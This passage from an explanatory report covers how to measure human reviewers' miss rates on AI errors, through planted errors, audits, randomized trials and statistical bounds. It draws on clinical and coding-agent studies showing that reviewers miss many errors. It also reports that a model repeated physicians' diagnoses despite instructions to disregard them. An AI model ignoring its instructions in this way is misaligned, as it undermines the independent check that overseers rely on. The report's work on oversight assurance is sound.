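A paired audit records how the clinician and the model each do alone, but a reviewer at work sees the model's answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend repeating their audit with clinicians using the model. In their invented example, the model gets 75 of 1,000 cases wrong, and clinicians working alone get 15 of those 75 wrong too. Suppose the clinicians then see the model's answers. In 5 of the 15 cases, the answer looks so odd that they reconsider and get the case right, but in 20 of the other 60 they abandon their own correct diagnosis. They now miss 30 of the 75 errors, or 40%, compared with 20% in the audit.

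Seeing a physician's answer can change the model's answer as well. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 US physicians. The model answered first for some physicians and second for others. When it answered second, it often repeated the physician's diagnoses, even though it was instructed to disregard them. An offline audit cannot detect this copying because it runs the model on the case alone. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion can also leave the physician's answer out of the prompt.

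The trial by Everett and colleagues does not show how often physicians missed an error when the model made one, because it scored answers on a 19-point scale and did not separate the cases in which the model was wrong. After physicians saw the model's second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Wrong advice may explain some of the 12, but the researchers would have to grade the model's advice in every case to find out, and they graded only 30 of its answers.

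### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant errors. An experimenter puts known mistakes into some of the AI's outputs, mixes those outputs with correct ones, and counts how many of the mistakes reviewers approve. Because the experimenter knows the right answers in advance, there is no need to debate them afterwards.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote the code, and automated checks tested its basic functions. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that made the checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, an error the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks did not cover every requirement.

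The defect was still in the final code in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, which gives a conditional miss probability of 61% and a risk reduction factor of 1.6. In four of the 43, the participant recognised the defect but could not fix it. All of these defects had already passed the automated checks, so in a safety case the 61% must be multiplied by the rate of errors that remain after those checks, not by the agent's total error rate.

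Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of these they only took a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In another five, they ran a test whose output exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived. Neither a log of reviewers' activity nor their own confidence is a good substitute for counting misses.

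The miss rate depended heavily on the defect. Participants missed 25% of the defects in one task, where the code ignored refunds when adding up a bill, and 92% in another. An experiment that used only defects like the billing one would have found a much lower miss rate. Miss rates also fell with skill, from 83% for beginners to 61% for intermediate programmers and 43% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

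Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. People can only plant mistakes they have thought of, so they never plant the ones that they and the reviewers would both overlook. Planted errors are also easier to catch if the experimenter spreads them evenly over the cases, because an AI's own errors tend to fall on hard cases. In the earlier example with ordinary and hard cases, spreading the errors evenly was enough to lower the measured miss rate from 23% to 3.9%. The bias can go the other way if the experimenter designs subtle errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did when they chose defects that would pass the checks. They recommend studying naturally occurring failures in larger code repositories.

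People also check more carefully when they know someone is testing them. After the first three tasks, participants in the coding study saw how their solutions had done, and their miss rate then fell from 72% to 49%. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks addressed the task's requirements. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may account for part of the improvement, but 72% is probably the better estimate of how often reviewers miss errors when they don't expect trouble.

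Researchers can reduce this effect by hiding what they are studying. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on manipulative website designs in which each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an AI agent that uses websites. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play and disagreed by skipping. As in real oversight, a person who did nothing approved everything. However, people in an experiment still know they are being observed.

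Errors are also far more common in experiments than in real use. In the coding study, the agent's code was wrong in four of every six tasks. Participants missed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 10 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers of an AI that errs on 2% of cases could do worse than the study's averages, because they would see about 49 correct answers for every wrong one.

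An organisation can test reviewers under more realistic conditions by planting a few errors in their ordinary work without telling them which items contain the errors. Ghanem recommends tracking how many of these errors reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often they overrule the AI with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules an AI known to make mistakes is not checking its work. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, because they encounter errors more often. If the AI errs on 2% of cases and the organisation plants errors in another 2%, reviewers encounter twice as many errors as they otherwise would.

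### Re-examining the errors that reviewers passed

An organisation can study the errors its AI has made instead of inventing errors. The AI and the reviewer work as normal, and independent judges later work out the right answer for a sample of the cases. The sample has to include answers the reviewer rejected as well as those the reviewer passed. Checking only the passed answers gives the escape probability, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewer caught.

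In the earlier example, an AI gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer misses half of these errors and wrongly overturns 98 correct answers. The reviewer therefore passes 9,802 answers and rejects 198. The judges recheck all 198 rejections and find that the AI was wrong in 100 of them. They also recheck a random tenth of the passed answers, 980, and find 10 errors, which suggests about 100 errors among all the passed answers. The estimated conditional miss probability is then 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on the 10 errors found in the sample.

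This design avoids several of the problems with planting errors. The errors are the AI's own, they occur at their natural frequency, and reviewers don't know which cases someone will examine later.

Like the paired audit, this method fails to count an error if the judges share the misconception behind it. Suppose the judges overlook 4 of the 10 errors in the sample. They find 6, estimate 60 escaped errors and calculate a miss probability of 60 / 160, or 37.5%. If they overlook 8, the result is 17%, and the risk reduction factor appears to be 6 instead of 2. The estimated miss probability is usually too low because judges are more likely to overlook errors the reviewer overlooked than errors the reviewer caught.

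Judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a misconception. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, two physicians graded each case and their scores had a correlation of 0.91, but only the final diagnosis had a correct answer set in advance. Judges are more useful if they have evidence the reviewer lacked, such as a biopsy, the patient's later condition or the result of running the program. They should also not know what the AI answered or what the reviewer decided.

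*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older example in which software that reads electrocardiograms wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The conditional miss probability was therefore about 25%, for a risk reduction factor of 4. These figures cover only false alarms. Atrial fibrillation that the software missed may be harder for clinicians to notice, because nothing prompts them to look.

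### Randomly assigning correct and wrong advice

A randomised trial can show how much of the reviewer's error the AI causes. Researchers prepare a correct and a wrong version of the AI's advice on the same case, then randomly assign each reviewer one version. Both groups face equally difficult cases, so any difference in their errors comes from the advice.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues, which found the loss of 14 to 18 percentage points mentioned earlier, used this design. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received unmodified advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

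The two ends of that range measure different things. The 14 points are the drop in a detailed diagnostic reasoning score, which gives partial credit and cannot be turned into a miss rate. The 18 points are the drop in how often the physician's top diagnosis was correct, which was 76.1% in the group with flawed advice and 90.5% in the other. The raw difference is 14.4 points, or 18.3 after statistical adjustment.

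These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they cover all six cases, and only three had wrong advice. If the physicians did as well as the control group on the three cases with unaltered advice, the difference in the other three was twice the average difference. Physicians would then have been wrong in about 38% of the cases with wrong advice using the raw figures, or 46% using the adjusted difference, assuming the two sets of cases were equally difficult.

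Some physicians never saw the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the other 30% did as well as the control group, those who did consult it were wrong in roughly 51% to 62% of the cases with wrong advice. This higher range is more relevant where the reviewer's job is to read the AI's answer, but it depends on another assumption. Qazi and colleagues could replace these estimates with a direct count by publishing the results for each case.

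The trial's design probably makes these figures lower than they would be in real use. Half the cases in the treatment group had wrong advice, and all the physicians had completed training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers also chose which cases would have errors, so the trial leaves out the extra misses that occur when an AI errs mostly on cases that physicians also find hard. On the other hand, 75 minutes for six cases may be less time than a careful reviewer would take.

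Random assignment can also test a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups saw wrong advice and the result is an average reasoning score, so it doesn't translate into a miss rate. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be with ChatGPT's own errors. Language models tend to share errors, so other models could find it easier to spot a mistake that a researcher inserted than one that ChatGPT made itself.

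*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions, making the first 10 correct to build the radiologists' trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the wrong rating 80% of the time, moderately experienced readers 75% and very experienced readers 55%. When it was right, all three groups were wrong about 20% of the time.

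The difference in reviewers' accuracy between right and wrong advice is weaker evidence of the advice's effect when the two kinds of advice come with different cases. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a decision-support system were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40% when it was wrong. If the system tended to fail on harder cases, the clinicians would have done worse on those cases even without it. The conditional miss probability, which is the chance that a clinician is wrong when the system is wrong, is 60% either way because it includes the effects of both bad advice and harder cases. A trial needs to separate the two effects only to find out whether changing the workflow would help.

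The table brings together the studies that allow a conversion.

| Task | Reviewers wrong when the AI was right | Reviewers wrong when the AI was wrong | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code with silent defects | No figure | 61% | 1.6 |
| Written medical cases (inferred, all physicians) | 9.5% | 38–46% | 2.2–2.6 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 20% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 18% | 55% | 1.8 |
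| Autism diagnosis | 37.5% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Electrocardiograms, false alarms only | No figure | About 25% | 4 |

All of these miss rates are far higher than the 5% in the running example, so a developer who claims that reviewers miss only 5% of an AI's errors would need evidence from its own reviewers. These rates shouldn't be used directly in a safety case for another task, because most of the tasks were difficult, several groups of reviewers were inexperienced, and the studies define a miss differently. A wrong mammogram rating, for instance, may be only one category away from the right one.

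The middle columns also show whether the review helps at all. Using the earlier notation, h₁ is the reviewer's error rate when the AI is right and h₂ the rate when it is wrong. The pair makes fewer errors than the AI alone only if the AI's error rate is above:

h₁ / (1 − h₂ + h₁)

For the autism study, this threshold is 0.375 / 0.775, or 48%. If the system were wrong less often than that, its suggestions alone would be more accurate than the clinicians using them. For the very experienced mammogram readers, the threshold is 28%. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer's two error rates would stay the same as the AI improved, which is doubtful, and that all errors are equally harmful. They are still consistent with a meta-analysis of clinical studies, cited by Amoei and colleagues, in which teams of people and language models did not reliably beat the better of the two alone.

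### Computing the coincident-failure ratio

An organisation can also use planted and natural errors together to measure the dependence ratio, which Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio. It divides the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI. Both kinds of error go into what Ghanem calls a probe set:

1. The AI works through a representative set of cases, and judges identify its errors.
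2. People who have not seen the AI's output plant errors in other answers, covering the same kinds of mistake.
3. Reviewers check both sets, mixed with correct answers, without knowing where any answer came from.
4. The organisation counts the misses in each set, separately for each kind of error.

The last step matters because a single overall ratio can mislead. In this invented example, the AI has answered 2,000 cases and got 60 wrong:

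| | Arithmetic slips | Omitted facts | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own errors | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Planted errors | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Miss rate on the AI's own errors | 5% | 50% | 35% |
| Miss rate on planted errors | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The reviewer is no worse at spotting the AI's arithmetic slips and omissions than planted errors of the same type. The reviewer misses the AI's errors 2.5 times as often overall only because omissions, which are hard to notice, make up two-thirds of the AI's errors but a fifth of the planted ones. The AI makes an error in 3% of cases and the reviewer misses 14% of planted errors, so if human and AI errors were independent, an error would escape in 0.42% of cases. The actual figure is 21 in 2,000, or 1.05%, which is again 2.5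 times as high.

A safety case needs the 35% figure rather than the ratio, because the ratio depends on which errors were planted, and two organisations with equally good reviewers could report very different ratios. The ratio is most useful between full audits, because planting errors takes little enough work to repeat every month, whereas finding the AI's own errors requires judges to recheck many correct answers. If an organisation finds next month that its reviewers miss 16% of the same mix of planted errors, it could multiply by 2.5 to estimate that they miss 40% of the AI's errors.

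That estimate holds only while the AI stays the same. Ghanem recommends remeasuring the ratio after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning, and reporting it with confidence intervals. He also advises organisations to keep the probe set confidential and replace its contents regularly, because an adversary who learned the contents could tailor attacks to them. Reviewers could learn them too, and would then miss fewer planted errors without getting better at catching new ones. None of the studies in the table gives a value for the ratio, because none measured the same reviewers on both natural errors and independently planted ones.

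Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the AI's verdict before recording their own judgement than when they see it afterwards, and says that finding no effect of order would refute him. Everett and colleagues varied the order in a trial. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% better on the diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This is not clear evidence against Ghanem's prediction, which concerns the cases where the model is wrong. Following the model usually helped, since the model alone averaged 87% on the full scale and physicians without it averaged 75%. A fair test would assign the order at random and count reviewers' misses only in the cases where the model is wrong.

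## How much data it takes to show a small miss rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of an AI's answers and lets no error through. If 10 of those answers were wrong, the reviewer has been tested only 10 times, because the other 990 contained no error to miss. The sample size for estimating a conditional miss probability is therefore the number of AI errors reviewed. With only 10, a reviewer who misses a quarter of all errors would still catch every one about 6% of the time.

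### When reviewers catch every error

Let q be the conditional miss probability, and assume for now that every error is equally hard to catch and that catching one has no bearing on the next. The reviewer catches one error with probability 1 − q, and all of n errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim a limit on q with 95% confidence, a team finds the n at which a reviewer exactly at that limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

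(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For a limit of 1%, n comes to 298.1, so the test needs 299 AI errors, all caught. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Quality engineers use the same figures for product testing. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives 299 tests without a failure for 99% reliability, and the documentation for the Python package *reliability* gives 2,995 for 99.9%.

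Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the limit after n errors without a miss is roughly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations.

If the reviewer misses some errors, the same reasoning still works. The upper limit is the value of q at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance. For one miss the equation is:

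(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Statisticians call these Clopper-Pearson or "exact" limits. Scholz (2007) explains that "exact" means the lowest probability of covering the true value, across all possible true values, equals the stated confidence. The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, fails when there are no misses because the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST gives exact intervals for samples with very few failures.

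| Claimed limit on the miss probability | Risk reduction factor | AI errors needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A team has to choose its column before the test. Suppose it plans for 299 errors, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473 errors. A reviewer who misses exactly 1% of errors would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%, not 95%.

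The reviewer's true miss rate also has to be well below the permitted rate for a good chance of passing. Someone who misses 0.5% of errors, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Someone who misses 0.1% still fails the test about one time in four.

### From errors to cases

An organisation doesn't know which answers are wrong until judges have established the right ones. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, finding 299 errors takes about 29,900 adjudicated cases. At 10 minutes a case, the reviewers would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person, not counting the judges' time. For a serious-harm outcome that occurs in roughly 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest a sample of about 1,000, which should include about 10 such events. They call this a floor for detection. If all 10 were AI errors and the reviewers caught every one,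 the upper limit on the miss probability would still be 26%.

A better AI makes this test longer. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, it takes 299,000 cases to collect the same 299 errors. But a safety case mainly needs to bound the escape probability, and that takes no more cases than before. If no errors escape in 29,900 cases, the escape probability is below about 0.01% whatever the AI's error rate. With an error rate of 1%, those cases contain 299 errors, which limit the miss probability to 1%. With an error rate of 0.1%, they contain about 30, which limit it to about 10%. Multiplying the error rate by the limit on the miss probability gives about 0.01% both times.

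Counting escapes directly also avoids multiplying two cautious limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. If the AI makes 30 errors in 3,000 cases and all are caught, the upper limits are about 1.4% for the AI's error rate and 9.5% for the miss probability, which multiply to 0.13%. The upper limit from counting escapes directly is 0.10%.

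When the judges recheck only a sample of the answers that reviewers passed, the precision of the estimated miss probability depends on how many missed errors they find. In the earlier example, they found 10 errors in 980 passed answers, and the estimate was 50%. The 95% interval around those 10 runs from about 5 to 18, which puts the miss probability between about a third and two-thirds.

### What makes the uncertainty larger

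The formulas assume that each reviewed error is an independent test. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects survived in 43 of 71 tasks (61%), with an exact 95% interval of roughly 48% to 72%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 71 tasks involved only 36 people and six programs, and miss rates varied widely with both the person's skill and the program.

Using only a few reviewers can completely undermine a clean test result. Suppose nine in ten potential reviewers never miss an error and the other one in ten misses 10% of errors, so the average miss probability is 1%. If every review had an independent 1% chance of a miss, a test of 300 errors would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. The table shows how often a clean record occurs with these reviewers.

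| Reviewers in the test | Errors each | Chance that they catch all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5% |
| 30 | 10 | 13% |
| 3 | 100 | 73% |

With three reviewers, the test result depends mostly on whether a careless reviewer happens to be among them. This doesn't matter if the same three people will do all the work in real use, but then the safety case covers only those three.

Errors also cluster by cause. An outdated guideline in the AI's sources might produce 40 wrong answers, and a reviewer who knows about the new guideline will catch all 40. If 300 errors come from 60 such causes, with five errors each, and the reviewer catches either all or none of the errors from each cause, the effective sample size is 60. If the reviewer then misses no errors, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

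Wrong reference answers matter most when the claimed miss rate is very small. If no escapes are found among about 300 errors, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%, but a single escape that the judges overlooked raises it to 1.6%. If the judges would recognise only half of the errors that escape, because they share some of the reviewers' misconceptions, finding no escapes supports a limit of about 2%. Collecting more cases doesn't help, since the judges would go on overlooking the same kind of error. Software testing has the same difficulty. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if an output is right, can be trusted.

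An update to the model restarts the count. An organisation that decides 100 cases a day, with an AI that errs on 1% of them, needs 299 days to collect 299 errors. If the developer replaces the model every three months, each version yields about 90 errors, so the upper limit on the miss rate can be no lower than 3.3%. The organisation can keep the old errors in the count only if it is confident that the update didn't introduce mistakes that reviewers find harder to catch.

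Software engineers face this problem when they fix bugs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that most models of software reliability assume repairs work, although a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they see to be sure a repair was harmless is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

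### The classic limits on testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

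Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed unless testers can assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, where each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently and receive one input a second, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. People could feasibly run the tests needed to establish the individual failure rates, but without the independence assumption, those rates are compatible with a chance anywhere from zero to about 1%. The probability that two versions fail together is a separate term in the calculation, so testers have to show that it is as small as the target for the whole system. This takes as much testing as the system would have needed anyway. The same is true of the escape probability, which is why the 29,900 cases above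 did not depend on how good the AI was.

Butler and Finelli also show how a long clean record can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. A hundred years of testing would probably turn up no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. They conclude that an experiment can disprove a model of joint failures but can't validate it for ultra-reliable software.

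With human reviewers, the problem arises at much less extreme error rates. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of cases and reviewers have a reference miss rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, one case in 10,000 would end in an escape. If reviewers actually miss 10% of this AI's errors, the rate is one in 1,000, and an audit of 1,000 cases still has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no escapes.

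Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach their target. Human review is slow in this sense, but the test has to include the reviewer, who can't work thousands of times faster than usual.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Similarly, someone who starts by considering every miss probability equally likely, then sees a reviewer catch 299 errors without a miss, should put the chance of at least one miss in the next 300 errors at 50%.

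Both results still allow modest claims to be proved. Showing a miss probability of 10% takes only 29 errors, and showing one of 1% takes many more but is possible. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say they did not set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though readers often credit the 1993 paper with one. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence anyone can collect about it, and what people already know about similar systems.

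### Ways to manage with fewer errors

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients for scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues start from a belief centred on that rate, with 95% confidence that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. When they varied the strength of the starting belief but kept its centre, the limit never rose above 0.4%.

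They also show that no starting belief is neutral. Several standard ways of expressing ignorance gave upper limits from almost zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. If a check catches all 299 errors in a test, two common starting beliefs give upper limits of about 1% and 0.64%. A team can avoid choosing between them by using Bayesian methods that assume the worst starting belief it can't rule out.

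If the prior belief about human reviewers is centred on the reference miss rate, it assumes that the AI's errors are about as easy to catch as others, which is what the test is meant to check. The reviewers' record with the previous version of the same AI is better evidence, though the new version may make subtler errors. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a run of past successes supports less than people expect. If a method succeeded in all five earlier projects and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds in the sixth is 6/7, or 86%. They calculate that combining such a record with a long clean test raises confidence only a little.

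Winkler and colleagues object to cautious limits in principle, because a limit that is cautious for one purpose may be reckless for another. They became interested in the problem when one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule-of-three limit on false positives implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their own estimate implied 5.3%. In a safety case, an upper limit on the miss probability normally errs on the side of safety, but it could still do harm if it led an organisation to replace a useful reviewer with a check that was worse but easier to test.

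A team can also choose cases where errors are common. In the earlier example, the AI errs on 30% of the hard cases and 1% of the ordinary ones, or 3.9% overall, so collecting 299 errors takes about 7,700 cases from the normal mix but only about 1,000 hard ones. This saves work only if the team assumes that reviewers catch errors on ordinary cases at least as well as on hard ones. Without that assumption, showing that the overall miss probability is below 1% still takes 69 errors from ordinary cases, because those cases produce 23% of the AI's errors. Only one ordinary case in 100 contains an error. The assumption is plausible in general, but could fail if reviewers pay less attention to cases that look routine.

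Amoei and colleagues use groups of cases differently, suggesting that when shared errors are concentrated in a group a hospital can identify, the model be restricted to the other cases. This narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. But the hospital needs enough errors to establish the pattern, and each group it examines separately has fewer errors than the full set of cases.

A third possibility is to count precursors, events that come close to an accident and happen more often. A review system could record each time a reviewer first accepted a wrong answer and then corrected it before release. Suppose this happens with 12 of 300 errors, or 4%, and one wrong acceptance in ten goes uncorrected. The 12 corrected cases would then be 90% of all wrong acceptances, which implies about 1.3 uncorrected ones, or escapes, equal to 0.4% of errors. But the one-in-ten figure has to be estimated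 from escapes that somebody found, which are as rare as before. Precursors are more useful for errors caused by haste or distraction, which reviewers may notice and correct, than for shared misconceptions. A reviewer who works from the same wrong record as the AI has no reason to reverse the acceptance, so the system records no precursor.

### Showing that errors are independent

Showing that human and AI errors are independent, so that their miss rates can be multiplied, takes even more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital turn down a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. If the confidence interval for that ratio includes 1.2, the audit is inconclusive.

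They calculate that, at the error rates in their invented audit, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, the upper end of the interval falls below the threshold only if the audit finds two or fewer shared errors, when about seven are expected. By the same calculation, an independent pair would need roughly 40,000 cases to pass 90% of the time.

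Strong dependence is easier to detect. In the invented audit, 15 shared errors give a double-fault rate of 1.5%, with an interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The dependence ratio is then between about 1.3 and 3.5, so the hospital can reject independence but knows little about how strong the dependence is. The clinicians were also wrong on 20% of the cases the model got wrong, with an exact interval of about 12% to 31%. If they missed exactly those errors when reviewing the model, the risk reduction factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 9.

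Estimates of error consistency, the chance-corrected agreement on which cases two parties get right, are no more precise. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by drawing trials at random from the data, with repeats, and recalculating error consistency each time. In simulations with a true value of 0.5 and 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. The difference between people and machines was roughly that large in the 2021 vision data they re-examined, which had between 160 and 640 images per condition.

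Kappa is harder to estimate when both parties are accurate. If both are nearly always right, a small sample may contain no errors by one of them, which makes kappa zero however similar the two are. Klein and colleagues found that this pulls estimates below the true value when trials are few. A safety team that tests good reviewers on a few hundred ordinary cases could therefore get a reassuringly low kappa for a pair whose errors are strongly linked. In the hospital audit, even with 1,000 cases, kappa could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.23, if the two error rates are taken as known. The basic resampling method also resamples trials rather than people, so its interval doesn't show how much the result would change with a different group of reviewers.

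## Bounding the combined failure when the dependence is unknown

A team that has seen too few AI errors to measure how often its reviewers miss them can still calculate the highest combined failure rate consistent with what it knows. Sometimes this upper bound is no better than the failure rate with no reviewer, but knowing a little more about the reviewers or the errors can lower it a great deal.

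### The widest possible range

Suppose an AI gets 2% of cases wrong, and a person working alone gets 5% of the same cases wrong. They can't both be wrong more often than the AI is, so they share errors on at most 2% of cases. They might also never be wrong together. For error rates a and h, the limits are:

max(0, a + h − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(a, h)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. If the errors were independent, the AI and the person would both be wrong in 0.1% of cases. That is near the bottom of the range, and the true figure could be up to 20 times as high. The lower limit rises above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%. If the AI gets 60% of some very hard cases wrong and the person gets 70% wrong, both must be wrong on at least 30% of them.

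The human check is guaranteed to reduce risk only if the person is more accurate than the AI. Otherwise, the upper limit on the combined failure rate is the AI's own error rate. If the AI errs on 20% of cases and the person on 5%, they are both wrong on at most 5%, so the risk reduction factor is at least 4. If developers then improve the AI until it errs on 10% of cases, the guaranteed factor falls to 2, and at 5% it falls to 1, although the person is as accurate as before.

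This guarantee holds only if the person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. A reference miss rate gives no such guarantee because it comes from a different set of errors. If the AI's error rate is 2% and the reference miss rate is 5%, the escape probability is certain only to be no higher than the AI's 2%.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, used the same limits to check THERP's five levels of dependence. In their example, the first event has a probability of 70% and the second 4%. Even if the second event happens only when the first does, its probability given the first is at most 4/70, or 5.7%. THERP gives 8.8% for low dependence and 100% for complete dependence, both above this maximum. The paper compares THERP's joint probabilities with conditional probabilities from the limits, but THERP's conditional probabilities also conflict with the limits.

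The proposed levels of dependence stay within the limits. High dependence is halfway between independence and the maximum, intermediate is halfway between independence and high, and low is halfway between independence and intermediate. If an AI errs on 2% of cases and a person errs on 5%, the probability that the person errs when the AI does is 52.5% at high dependence, 29% at intermediate and 17% at low. The repeated halving has no more evidence behind it than THERP's weights.

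### The square-root method

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the probability of a core melt in US reactors, needed a single number for failures whose dependence nobody had measured. It took the value under independence as a lower bound and the value under strong dependence as an upper bound, multiplied the two and took the square root. With the 2% and 5% above, that gives:

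√(0.1% × 2%) = 0.45%

The lower bound here is the combined failure probability that independence predicts. The two failures can coincide less often than that, but using the true minimum of zero would make every estimate zero.

When the person's error rate is at least as high as the AI's, the method in effect replaces the person's rate with its square root. A 5% error rate becomes a 22% probability that the person errs when the AI has erred, a 1% rate becomes 10%, and a 0.01% rate becomes 1%. The estimate therefore keeps falling as the person improves, whereas the beta-factor model has a floor set by shared causes. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, noticed that when operators repeat a mistake on several components, the method underestimates the repeated error more as the individual error becomes rarer.

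The study justified the square root by assuming that the unknown probability followed a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the two bounds placed symmetrically around its middle. Bounds limit the range of possible values but don't determine which values in that range are more likely, so they can't justify this curve or any other.

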